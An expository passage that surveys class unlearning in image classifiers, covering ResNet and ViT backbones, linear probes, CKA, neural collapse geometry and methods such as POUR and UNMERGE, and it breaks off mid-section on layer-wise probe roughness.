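# Where image classifiers store class information, and whether a class can be removed

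## Image backbones and the task of removing a class

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, including cats, frogs and trucks. ImageNet, the usual large set, has a thousand classes. Training adjusts all the weights together on images of every class, and the procedure does not reserve any part of the network for a particular class. Class unlearning is the attempt to remove one class from a trained network without training a new one. Whether a small, local change can do this depends on how the network stores what it has learned about the class.

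Most image classifiers share one overall form, which Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write as

$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b.$$

The backbone $\phi$ consists of all the layers that turn an image $x$ into its final feature vector. The head is the linear layer $(W, b)$ that turns this vector into scores. The score for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the one row of $W$ for that class and $b_k$ is its bias. A class is therefore trivial to locate in the head, and all the difficulty lies in the backbone, which has no separate row for each class.

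### Two kinds of backbone

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family of convolutional networks that includes ResNet-18, which most of the unlearning experiments use. A convolution slides a small filter over the image and applies the same weights at every position. Each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the first part of the network, the stem, applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels and then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves maps of 56 × 56 positions. Over the next four stages, the maps shrink from 56 positions across to 28, 14 and 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 128, 256 and 512. Average pooling then replaces each of the 512 final maps with its mean, and those 512 numbers form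 the feature vector that goes to the head.

Each stage has two residual blocks, and each block has two 3 × 3 convolutions. With the stem's convolution and the head that makes the 18 layers of the name, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts them. A residual block computes

$$y = F(x) + x,$$

where $F$ stands for the two convolutions, so the block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and would shrink too fast in the ImageNet stem. The CIFAR-10 variant in *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) therefore starts with a 3 × 3 convolution that keeps the full resolution.

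A vision transformer (ViT) has no convolutional stages. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a token, one item in the sequence that a transformer processes. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 tokens. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the ViT-Base model, and the network adds a learned position embedding to mark the patch's location. The network also adds a class token to the front of the sequence. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers the information used to classify it.

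ViT-Base has 12 layers, each with two sublayers. In the attention sublayer every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on their content. The MLP sublayer, a small two-layer network, then processes each token by itself. Both add their result to the vector that is already there:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

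Here MSA is attention and LN is a normalisation step that rescales each vector. Researchers call the running vector $z$ the residual stream. After the last layer, the head takes only the class token's vector, normalised once more.

Because of these additions, the class token's last state before the final normalisation is exactly its starting vector plus the outputs of 24 sublayers, so a researcher trying to locate a class can work out what each sublayer contributed. These contributions are harder to separate in ResNet-18, because it applies a nonlinearity after every addition and reshapes the running features when the number of channels changes. A 3 × 3 convolution combines only neighbouring positions, whereas attention can combine opposite corners of the picture in the first layer. A transformer has to learn from data the spatial structure that is built into a convolution. Zhao, Luca and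 Triantafillou (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* that practitioners therefore often pretrain vision transformers on a large set and then fine-tune them on the smaller one they care about. Both rounds of training may then leave traces of a class to be removed.

### Class unlearning and the network it should match

Class unlearning starts by splitting the training set in two. The forget set $D_f$ holds every image of the class to be removed (the forget class), and the retain set $D_r$ holds the images of all the other classes (the retain classes). An unlearning algorithm takes the original network, trained on both sets, and changes it into an unlearned one. The standard of comparison is a retrained reference, which is trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone and shows what the network would have been without the forget class. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments,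 the reference has the same initialisation and training protocol as the original.

Alternatives to retraining are needed because retraining is slow. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that retraining a ResNet-18 after removing a tenth of the images from CIFAR-10 took about 43 minutes, while fine-tuning the existing network with random labels took under 3 minutes. This difference makes retraining impractical for large networks or when deletion requests keep arriving.

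Forgetting a class differs from forgetting individual examples. In the same experiment, Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training images, drawn from all ten classes. Their retrained network still classified 94.8% of the removed images correctly, about as well as the test images (94.3%), because many similar cats and trucks remained in the training set. An unlearning method that reduced accuracy on the removed images to zero would have been badly wrong. When a whole class is removed, the retrained network has seen no examples with that label, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments its accuracy on the class was 0%.

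Individual examples also require other measures. Zhao and colleagues use a memorisation score, which is the probability that a network classifies an image correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training on everything except that image. The score is low for most images and high for only a minority. Membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given image was in the training data, also suits questions about the privacy of individual images. Gao and colleagues do not use it for class unlearning, where the issue is whether anyone can restore the network's ability to recognise the class.

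People want to remove a class for several reasons. Fan and colleagues trace the field to data-protection law and the "right to be forgotten". In a face-recognition network where each class is one person, a person's deletion request is a request to remove a class. Gao and colleagues add copyrighted material, harmful or biased data, and simply wanting to drop a category from a classifier. Zhao and colleagues list data that turned out to be wrong, poisoned or obsolete. These purposes require different things. A shop that stops selling a product only needs its classifier to stop naming that product. The person in the face-recognition network needs more than that, because someone who obtains the weights might find that the features still distinguish that person's face.

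### Measuring what is left

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-class test images that the network itself still labels correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retain classes. Fan and colleagues instead report "unlearning accuracy", which is one minus the accuracy on the forget set itself, so a higher number in their tables means more forgetting.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed linear probes as a way to measure class information in a network's layers, which its predictions alone may not reveal. The experimenter freezes the network, collects the features $h$ of one layer for many labelled images, and trains a new classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(Vh + c)$ on them, with its own weights $V$ and biases $c$. Training this classifier is a convex problem with no poor local optima, so a low score is unlikely to result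 from failed training.

How to interpret a probe's accuracy depends on its input features and its labels. Early convolutional layers have too many features to probe easily (56 × 56 × 64, or about 200,000, in the first stage of ResNet-18), so Alain and Bengio first averaged each channel of their ResNet over all positions, which discarded any information that depended on position. Gao and colleagues train a probe on all the classes at once, so guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, train one only to separate the forget class from everything else, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 60% would be strong evidence in the first case and very little in the second.

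A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, rather than how much information the layer contains. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, yet probes tend to do better on later layers.

Nearest-class-mean accuracy needs no training at all. For each class $k$ the experimenter averages the feature vectors of its images into a class mean $\mu_k$, also called a prototype, and assigns every test image to the class with the closest mean:

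$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_k \rVert_2.$$

Before unlearning, all these measures tend to agree. Averaged over the ten possible forget classes, Gao and colleagues' original ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 93.98% on the forget class with its own head, 94.02% with a linear probe and 93.99% with nearest class means. This agreement is expected from neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer features to cluster tightly around their class means late in training. If the measures diverge after unlearning, the head and the features no longer match.

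The remaining tool compares two networks. Two ResNets from different random starts may learn much the same thing with their units in a different order, so comparing them unit by unit is pointless. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to this problem, compares relations between images instead: do two images that are similar in one network's features also come out similar in the other's? Put the features of the same $n$ images into matrices $X$ and $Y$, one row per image, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

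$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating a feature space or scaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged, and the two networks may have different widths. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect alignment, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind.

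The choice of images matters a good deal when CKA is used to evaluate class unlearning. With equal numbers of images per class, pairs that involve the forget class make up 19% of all pairs in a ten-class test set but only 2% in a hundred-class one, so CKA over all of CIFAR-100 can be close to 1 even if the representations of the forget class have changed a lot. Comparing with a retrained reference model also still requires the retraining, and Gao and colleagues list the computation this takes as a drawback of the measure.

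### What the basic methods optimise

Many unlearning methods build on one of three objectives. One is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the classification loss on the forget set. Because this loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent alone can wreck the whole network, so a common version adds ordinary training on the retain set. Hatami and colleagues minimise the retain loss minus 0.1 times the forget loss.

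Random relabelling gives each forget-class image a wrong label $y'$ drawn at random and fine-tunes on the result. Fan and colleagues use it with a second term that protects the other classes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f,\; y'\neq y}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y')\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain classes count. (Their full method, SalUn, also restricts which weights may change.)

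Distillation uses the original network as a teacher. In Hatami and colleagues' version, the new network learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on retain images and to spread its probability evenly over all classes on forget images. SCRUB, another distillation method, instead trains the network to move its outputs on forget images away from the teacher's.

All of these losses depend only on the network's outputs, so any weights that produce the target scores satisfy them, including weights that differ from the original only in the head. The targets also differ from what a retrained network would produce. A network trained without cats would presumably classify most cats as dogs rather than spread them evenly across trucks, ships and frogs.

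### Zero forget accuracy with every feature intact

Logit masking makes the weakness of output measures plain. A logit is a class's score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The method sets the forget class's logit to minus infinity whenever the network runs, which makes the class's probability exactly zero, and it changes no weights. Hatami and colleagues included it among their baselines. On CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs that each removed one class, it gave these test accuracies:

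| Network | Version | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Original | 84.80 | 75.60 |
| ResNet-18 | Logit masking | 86.82 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Retrained | 85.96 | 0.00 |
| ViT | Original | 73.89 | 76.50 |
| ViT | Logit masking | 77.81 | 0.00 |
| ViT | Retrained | 76.88 | 0.00 |

Masking scores better than retraining on both measures, for both architectures. Retain accuracy even rises above the original model's, because the network can no longer mistake a dog for a cat once "cat" is removed from the possible outputs. But masking leaves every feature in the backbone unchanged, so a linear probe would get the same score as before, and anyone who has the weights can leave the mask out.

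Gao and colleagues got much the same result as a mask from standard unlearning methods when they froze the backbone and trained only the head. On CIFAR-10, random relabelling then reached 93.39% retain accuracy, slightly better than the 92.93% it reached when the whole network could change, and forget accuracy was 0% in both cases. Forget accuracy can therefore fall to zero without any change to the backbone. Even a network retrained without the class separates images of that class to a considerable degree, so a high probe score does not prove that unlearning failed, and probe results need a reference for comparison.

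Showing that a local change removes a class requires answering three questions. The first is at which depths of the backbone the features begin to distinguish the class from others. The second is how the class information is divided among units and directions, and how many of those the retain classes also depend on. The third is whether editing only a few of those units and directions removes the class from the features or only from the predictions.

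## What the geometry of trained classifiers predicts

In neural collapse, last-layer features cluster tightly around their class means, and the means end up as far apart as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured and named this pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. One can calculate what it takes to remove a class from a collapsed network, and the requirements differ for the predictions and the features.

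The pattern emerges in the terminal phase of training, which begins once the network classifies almost every training image correctly. Further training can barely reduce the error, but it still lowers the loss by raising the probability the network assigns to the correct classes. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three convolutional families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets and tracked the last-layer features during training.

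### The four properties

Let $\mu_k$ be the mean over the training images in class $k$, $\mu_G$ the mean over all training images, and $K$ the number of classes. Neural collapse has four parts, which develop together.

The features shrink to their class means. If $h_{i,k}$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th image in class $k$, the covariance within classes goes to zero:

$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,k}\,(h_{i,k}-\mu_k)(h_{i,k}-\mu_k)^\top \to 0.$$

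The centred class means $\mu_k - \mu_G$ become equally long and equally far apart. Writing $v_k$ for the centred mean scaled to length 1,

$$v_j \cdot v_k \to -\frac{1}{K-1} \quad \text{for } j \neq k.$$

This value follows from the symmetry. The $v_k$ sum to zero, so if every pair has the same cosine $c$, then $0 = \lVert \sum_k v_k \rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)c$. Such points form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. With ten classes the angle between two means is about 96°, and with a hundred it is less than 91°.

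The rows of the head line up with the class means. If $M$ is the matrix whose columns are the centred means,

$$\left\lVert \frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F} \right\rVert_F \to 0.$$

Finally, the network's decision becomes the nearest-class-mean rule:

$$\arg\max_k \,(w_k\cdot h + b_k) \to \arg\min_k \lVert h-\mu_k\rVert_2.$$

Because the $v_k$ sum to zero, each equals minus the sum of the others. So even in this ideal case, no class's direction is independent of the others, and any edit along $v_k$ also affects all the retain classes equally.

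### Forgetting with the head alone

Take $K = 4$, set $w_k = v_k$ and leave out the biases. An image of class 1 then sits exactly at $v_1$, and it scores 1 for its own class and −1/3 for each of the others. To remove class 4, flip the sign of its row in the head, so that $w_4 = -v_4$:

| Image | Head | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (retain) | Original | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
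| Class 1 (retain) | Row 4 flipped | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Class 4 (forget) | Original | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Class 4 (forget) | Row 4 flipped | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |

The classifier no longer labels any class 4 image as class 4. The other three classes tie on these images, though in a real network each image's small deviation from its class mean would break the tie. Images of the other three classes keep their labels, but their lead over the runner-up falls from 4/3 to 2/3. The backbone has not changed, so every feature vector is the same as before.

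To remove class 4, the row has to become $-t\,v_4$, with $t$ between 1/3 and 3. Setting the row to zero would not be enough, because images of class 4 would then score 0 for their own class, which is still higher than their score of −1/3 for each other class. If $t$ went above 3, retain images would start to get the label "class 4". For $K$ classes the range runs from $1/(K-1)$ to $K-1$, so it widens as classes are added.

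Gao and colleagues proved that gradient ascent leads to this kind of solution without anyone designing it. They assumed a collapsed network whose class means stay fixed, and minimised the average retain loss minus the forget loss, with weight decay. When the forget class is $k$, the resulting head satisfies

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\mu_i + \beta\mu_k \quad (i\neq k),$$

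with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The forget row points away from its own class mean, and each retain row tilts a little towards it, which helps the retain classes absorb the forget images. A corollary shows that no training image of the forget class then gets its old label.

The corollary does not cover the retain classes. If the proportionality factor is 1 and the means are unit vectors, an image from a retain class scores $\alpha - \beta/(K-1)$ for its own class and $(1-\gamma)/(K-1)$ for the forget class. It keeps its label only if $\alpha$ exceeds $(\beta + 1 - \gamma)/(K-1)$, which the stated ranges do not guarantee. The claim that accuracy on the retain classes is preserved therefore depends on experiments.

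Those experiments mostly support the prediction. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, gradient ascent with retain training brought forget accuracy to 0% whether it changed the whole network or only the head. Retain accuracy fell from 74.61% to 69.90% when the whole network changed, but only to 73.28% when just the head did. SCRUB was less effective in the same test, leaving 5% forget accuracy when restricted to the head. A method that suppresses the forget class's directions in the weights left 68% forget accuracy when removing three CIFAR-10 classes through the head, but it also left 57% when applied to the whole network.

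The misalignment also appears when the backbone is free to change. For each class, Gao and colleagues measured the distance between the head row and the centred class mean, both scaled to length 1. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, this distance grew for the forget class and hardly changed for the retain classes.

### Projecting the class out of the features

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, used the same geometry to aim at the features themselves. Their definition of representation-level unlearning asks that the features of the unlearned network have nearly the same distribution as those of the retrained reference:

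$$d\big(P_{\text{unlearned}},\, P_{\text{retrained}}\big) < \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions and the images come from the whole dataset, forget class included. Le and colleagues estimate this closeness with CKA.

The closed-form version of their method, POUR-P, removes one direction from the last-layer features. If $u$ is the forget class, it multiplies every feature vector by

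$$P = I - \frac{w_u w_u^\top}{\lVert w_u\rVert^2},$$

which deletes the component along $w_u$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it. Le and colleagues proved that the remaining $K-1$ class means, rescaled to length 1, again form a regular simplex.

This is easy to check for four classes. Since $v_i\cdot v_u = -1/3$, the projection turns a retain mean $v_i$ into $v_i + \tfrac13 v_u$. Its squared length is $1 - 1/9 = 8/9$, and the inner product of two projected means is $-1/3 - 1/9 = -4/9$. Their cosine is therefore

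$$\frac{-4/9}{8/9} = -\frac12,$$

which is $-1/(K-1)$ for three classes. A tetrahedron seen along the line through one corner looks like an equilateral triangle, and that triangle is what a collapsed network trained on the three retain classes would have. The cost is small: each retain mean loses $1/(K-1)^2$ of its squared length, a ninth for four classes and about 1% for ten.

POUR-P is nevertheless equivalent to changing the head. The head is linear, so $W(Pz) = (WP)z$, and one can multiply the head by $P$ once and leave the features unchanged. The forget row of $WP$ is zero, and the retain rows are $v_i + v_u/(K-1)$, the same tilt towards the forget class that Gao and colleagues derived. This tilt makes the retain rows sum to zero, so the retain scores of any image also sum to zero and at least one of them is zero or higher. A zero row therefore suffices here, because the forget class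 always scores exactly zero and can at best tie for the highest score.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that POUR-P leaves the encoder unchanged. The distillation version, POUR-D, tries to move the effect into the backbone. A copy of the backbone, $\phi_s$, trains on forget images only, to minimise

$$\lVert \phi_s(x) - P\phi(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the original backbone. In a collapsed network $Pv_u = 0$, so the copy learns to send every forget image to the origin. The head then gives all retain classes equal scores, and the theorem in *POUR* treats this uniform prediction as complete forgetting.

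But the origin is separate from the retain means. With four classes, it lies about 0.94 from each of the three, and the forget images are all at the origin, so a nearest-class-mean classifier that includes the forget class would recognise them perfectly. A linear probe trained on all four classes could do so too, by giving the forget class a zero weight vector and a small positive bias. A linear probe trained only to separate the forget class from the rest would fail, because the origin is inside the triangle of retain means and no straight line separates it from all three. The theorem proves that the retain classes end up arranged as in a retrained network, but the definition also requires the forget images to match, and the theorem does not prove that a retrained network would put them at the origin.

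Le and colleagues compared the unlearned ResNet-18 features with the retrained ones. Their Representation Unlearning Score (RUS) is the harmonic mean of two CKA values, one over forget images and one over retain images. Unlike POUR, the fine-tuning baseline has access to the retain images.

| Dataset | Network | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | CKA with retrained, forget images | RUS |
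|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 94.47 | 95.03 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | POUR-P | 94.97 | 0.00 | as original | as original |
| CIFAR-10 | POUR-D | 92.86 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 93.96 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 77.69 | 92.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | POUR-P | 77.65 | 0.00 | as original | as original |
| CIFAR-100 | POUR-D | 73.44 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
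| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | 76.32 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The projection works almost perfectly for changing predictions, as expected from the algebra. The evidence for representation-level unlearning is much weaker. POUR-D had the highest RUS among the methods that see only forget images. But the original network had forgotten nothing, and POUR-D scored only 0.05 above it on CIFAR-10 and below it on CIFAR-100.

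A second version of the score does not detect this problem. It needs no retrained network and is higher the more the forget features differ from those of the original network. On CIFAR-10, POUR-D scored 0.85 and the retrained network scored 0.84. POUR-D had moved the forget features about as far from the original as retraining does, but to a different place.

### How far down the geometry reaches

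Everything so far concerns the last feature vector. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) looked for the same four properties in earlier layers of fully connected networks, plain convolutional networks and ResNets, on four ten-class datasets. They counted a layer's features as collapsed if variation within classes made up less than about 20% of the total, a looser requirement than shrinkage to a point. To measure the alignment between weights and means, they compared the space spanned by the class means with the main input directions of the layer's weight matrix.

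Each network had a layer after which every layer met the conditions for collapse. In those layers, within-class variation stayed a small share of the total, and a nearest-class-mean classifier on the features agreed with the whole network's predictions. The simplex was most exact near the output and rougher in the earlier collapsed layers, particularly in the convolutional networks.

Rangamani and colleagues tested whether what the collapsed layers learn affects accuracy. They took ten-layer fully connected networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), fixed some of the upper layers to a simplex pattern in advance, and trained only the layers below. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy, but fixing layers further down did. Most of the separation between classes happens in the bottom half of the network, and the top half adds little to it.

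Each collapsed layer therefore has its own copy of the simplex. Removing a class by projection at the last layer leaves the earlier copies intact, and anyone with the weights can read the features there. Below the collapsed layers, images of one class differ too much for a single direction to represent them, and neural collapse does not predict what an edit would do.

Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, offer an argument that does cover those layers. Suppose an unlearning method changes a layer's weight matrix by $\Delta$. The layer's output for a retain image with input $x$ then changes by $\Delta x$, so the damage depends on how strongly retain inputs vary along the directions that $\Delta$ acts on. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the average of $xx^\top$ over retain images, and let $P_R$ project onto the top $r$ eigenvectors. Then

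$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{retain}} \lVert \Delta x\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lambda_1 \lVert \Delta P_R\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_{r+1}\lVert \Delta\rVert_F^2.$$

Early layers respond to edges and textures that occur in images of every class. The strongest directions for forget images are therefore also the strongest for retain images, so both $\lambda_1$ and $\lVert\Delta P_R\rVert_F$ are large, and an edit big enough to affect the forget class can do a lot of harm to the retain classes. Deep layers respond to patterns more specific to each class, so the two sets of directions overlap less.

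Tang and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with the five tree classes as the forget set. For each main forget direction, they measured the length of its projection onto the retain subspace, which is 1 if the direction lies entirely in that subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. This overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first two stages and 0.4 to 0.6 in the fourth.

The bound is an upper limit, so it shows only that early edits may be harmful. Tang and colleagues kept only 16 retain directions at every depth. In a collapsed layer, the 95 retain classes would spread over about 95 directions, and a random direction from that space would have an overlap of about $\sqrt{16/95} \approx 0.41$ with any 16 of them. This cap may therefore account for some of the apparent separation in the deep layers, and so for some of the measured fall in overlap. The high overlap in the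 early layers is harder to attribute to the cap, and it matters most for the claim that a class has no separate place there.

### When the assumptions fail

The supplement to *POUR* lists the conditions for neural collapse, including balanced classes, training to near-zero error and a feature vector with at least $K-1$ dimensions. Common unlearning experiments meet these conditions to different degrees.

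Papyan and colleagues balanced every dataset, discarding images where necessary. With classes of unequal size, the angles between class means may differ, or a class may have several centres. If the class means formed a perfect simplex, removing any class would also affect the remaining classes equally. In Le and colleagues' test on image segmentation, where some classes cover far more pixels than others, the effect varied a lot. Removing cats lowered the remaining classes' intersection over union, which measures how well predicted regions match the true ones, by 7.4 points, while removing bicycles lowered it by 1.4.

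ResNet-18 has 512 features, enough to meet the dimension condition for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A simplex for the thousand ImageNet classes needs 999 dimensions, so the exact geometry is impossible in both ResNet-18 and ViT-Base, which has 768 features.

The effect of training length is gradual, because neural collapse is a matter of degree. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), its features begin to appear before the terminal phase of training and strengthen during it. A bigger problem is that the theory describes training images, while forget accuracy is usually measured on test images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test data. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further and concludes that the feature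 layers of deep networks do not support the neural collapse hypothesis at all.

The head-only result, however, does not require full collapse. It mainly requires class means that are far apart and a head consistent with them. Gao and colleagues' original ResNets had this property on test images even where accuracy was modest. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the head classified 58.8% of forget-class images correctly and the nearest-class-mean rule 60.0%. Claims about erasing features depend much more on exact collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that representations which look collapsed still contain fine-grained structure, which removing the class mean would not necessarily remove.

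Le and colleagues tested for collapse by comparing the average angle between head rows with the simplex value, and found an almost perfect match on every dataset. This is weak evidence for collapse, because cross-entropy training with weight decay pulls the sum of the rows towards zero, and any $K$ equally long vectors that sum to zero have an average cosine of exactly $-1/(K-1)$, no matter how much the individual angles vary. The spread of the angles would be more informative, and measurements of the features would be more informative still.

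Pretrained transformers fit the theory least well. None of the networks in which Papyan and colleagues and Rangamani and colleagues found collapse were transformers. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, for only ten epochs. Le and colleagues used the same architecture for PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, but trained only a new head, so no training had pushed the features to collapse by tissue type. POUR-P still cut forget accuracy from 96.8% to 0% and lowered retain accuracy only from 87.5% to 87.1%, so success at the output is not evidence that a backbone has collapsed.

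This case is also a problem for the definition of representation-level unlearning. The retrained reference for PathMNIST was a new head on the same frozen backbone, so the original features already matched the reference exactly. POUR-D changed them anyway, and retain accuracy fell to 81.1%, with 7.9% forget accuracy remaining. The backbone's general-purpose ImageNet features separated the tissue classes even though it had never trained on any of them.

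## Probing each layer for class information

Neural collapse describes only the layers near the output. For the rest of the backbone, researchers have to measure where a class becomes readable, usually with linear probes. In 2016, Alain and Bengio probed convolutional networks and found that probe accuracy rises steadily with depth. According to *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026), Raghu and colleagues found in 2021 that a vision transformer's layers resemble one another more closely than a convolutional network's do. If each layer changes the features only a little, there is no obvious layer where a class appears, and editing any one layer may remove little.

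### Linear probes and nearest neighbours give different depths

Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and fitted linear probes to its four stages every five epochs (passes through the training set). Probes on deeper stages performed better, as Alain and Bengio had found. By the end of training, though, the probe on the third stage was almost as good as the one on the fourth, so the fourth stage added very little that a linear classifier could use.

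A readout based on neighbours puts the change much later. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, took 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes, and found the 30 nearest neighbours of each image in the features of a layer. The score for layer $\ell$ is the average share of these neighbours that belong to the same class as the image:

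$$\chi_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_\ell(i)}{30},$$

where $n_\ell(i)$ counts the same-class neighbours of image $i$. Random neighbours would give about 0.003. In a ResNet-152, the score was still only 0.10 at layer 142, and it then jumped to 0.72 in the few layers that remained. Nine other convolutional networks also showed a rise close to the output, and the rise tended to be later and sharper in the deeper ones.

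Doimo also looked for clusters, meaning regions where images lie unusually close together. At layer 34, all the images formed one cluster. By layer 97 there were two large clusters, one mostly of animals and one mostly of man-made objects, and these still held 97% of the images at layer 142. By layer 148 they had broken up into clusters for insects, birds, ships and buildings. Clusters for single classes appeared in later layers.

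The steady rise and the late jump can both be real, because a linear probe can rely on a few useful directions, while distances between images depend on all of them. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the means of two classes differ by 6 in one feature and are equal in the rest. A linear probe would classify 99.9% of images correctly. But the squared distance between two images would average 20,000 within a class and 20,036 between classes, with a standard deviation of about 280, so an image's nearest neighbours would come from both classes.

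In the middle layers of a ResNet-152, a neighbour-based check would find little information about individual classes even before unlearning, so a low score there afterwards would be poor evidence that the class had been removed.

### Smooth change in ViT, irregular change in ConvNeXt

Mahaut and Baroni compared four large networks layer by layer. A vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, were image classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. The other two, DINOv2 and iGPT, were transformers trained without labels. DINOv2 learns by self-distillation, which means it trains on targets produced by a version of itself. iGPT learns to predict each pixel in an image from the ones before it.

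| Network | Architecture | Training objective | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Classification | 304 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Classification | 350 |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | Self-distillation | 1,136 |
| iGPT | Transformer | Next-pixel prediction | 1,362 |

To compare two layers, Mahaut and Baroni used information imbalance. For each of $N$ images, they found the nearest neighbour in one feature space, $A$, and looked up how close the same neighbour ranks in the other, $B$, where rank 1 is the closest image. The score is the average rank, rescaled:

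$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1 \big\rangle.$$

If the nearest neighbours are the same in both spaces, the average rank is 1 and the score is close to 0. If neighbours in $A$ are scattered at random in $B$, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the score is about 1. A low score therefore means the layers are similar, whereas with CKA a high score does. Unlike CKA, the score depends on direction. If $A$ encodes colour and shape but $B$ encodes only colour, images that are close in $A$ will also be close in $B$, but images that are close in $B$ may be far apart in $A$ because their shapes differ. So $\Delta(A \to B)$ is low and $\Delta(B \to A)$ is high.

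With 10,000 images, the score between two layers of the same network mostly grew with the distance between them. DINOv2 and ViT changed smoothly, and ViT's middle layers were already very similar to its late ones. All of iGPT's layers were alike, with scores of 0.15 or less. ConvNeXt was the exception, as its score against the middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, rose to about 0.3 at layer 6 and fell back below 0.2 at layer 7. The differences between adjacent layers had a standard deviation of at least 0.1 in ConvNeXt and less than 0.05 in the other three networks. ConvNeXt was the least smooth at every sample size Mahaut and Baroni tried.

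They then tested whether these jumps affect single classes. For each ImageNet class and each layer, they trained a separate linear probe to detect that class alone. If $a_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, a class's roughness is the standard deviation of the steps:

$$\text{roughness} = \mathrm{SD}_\ell\,(a_{\ell+1} - a_\ell).$$

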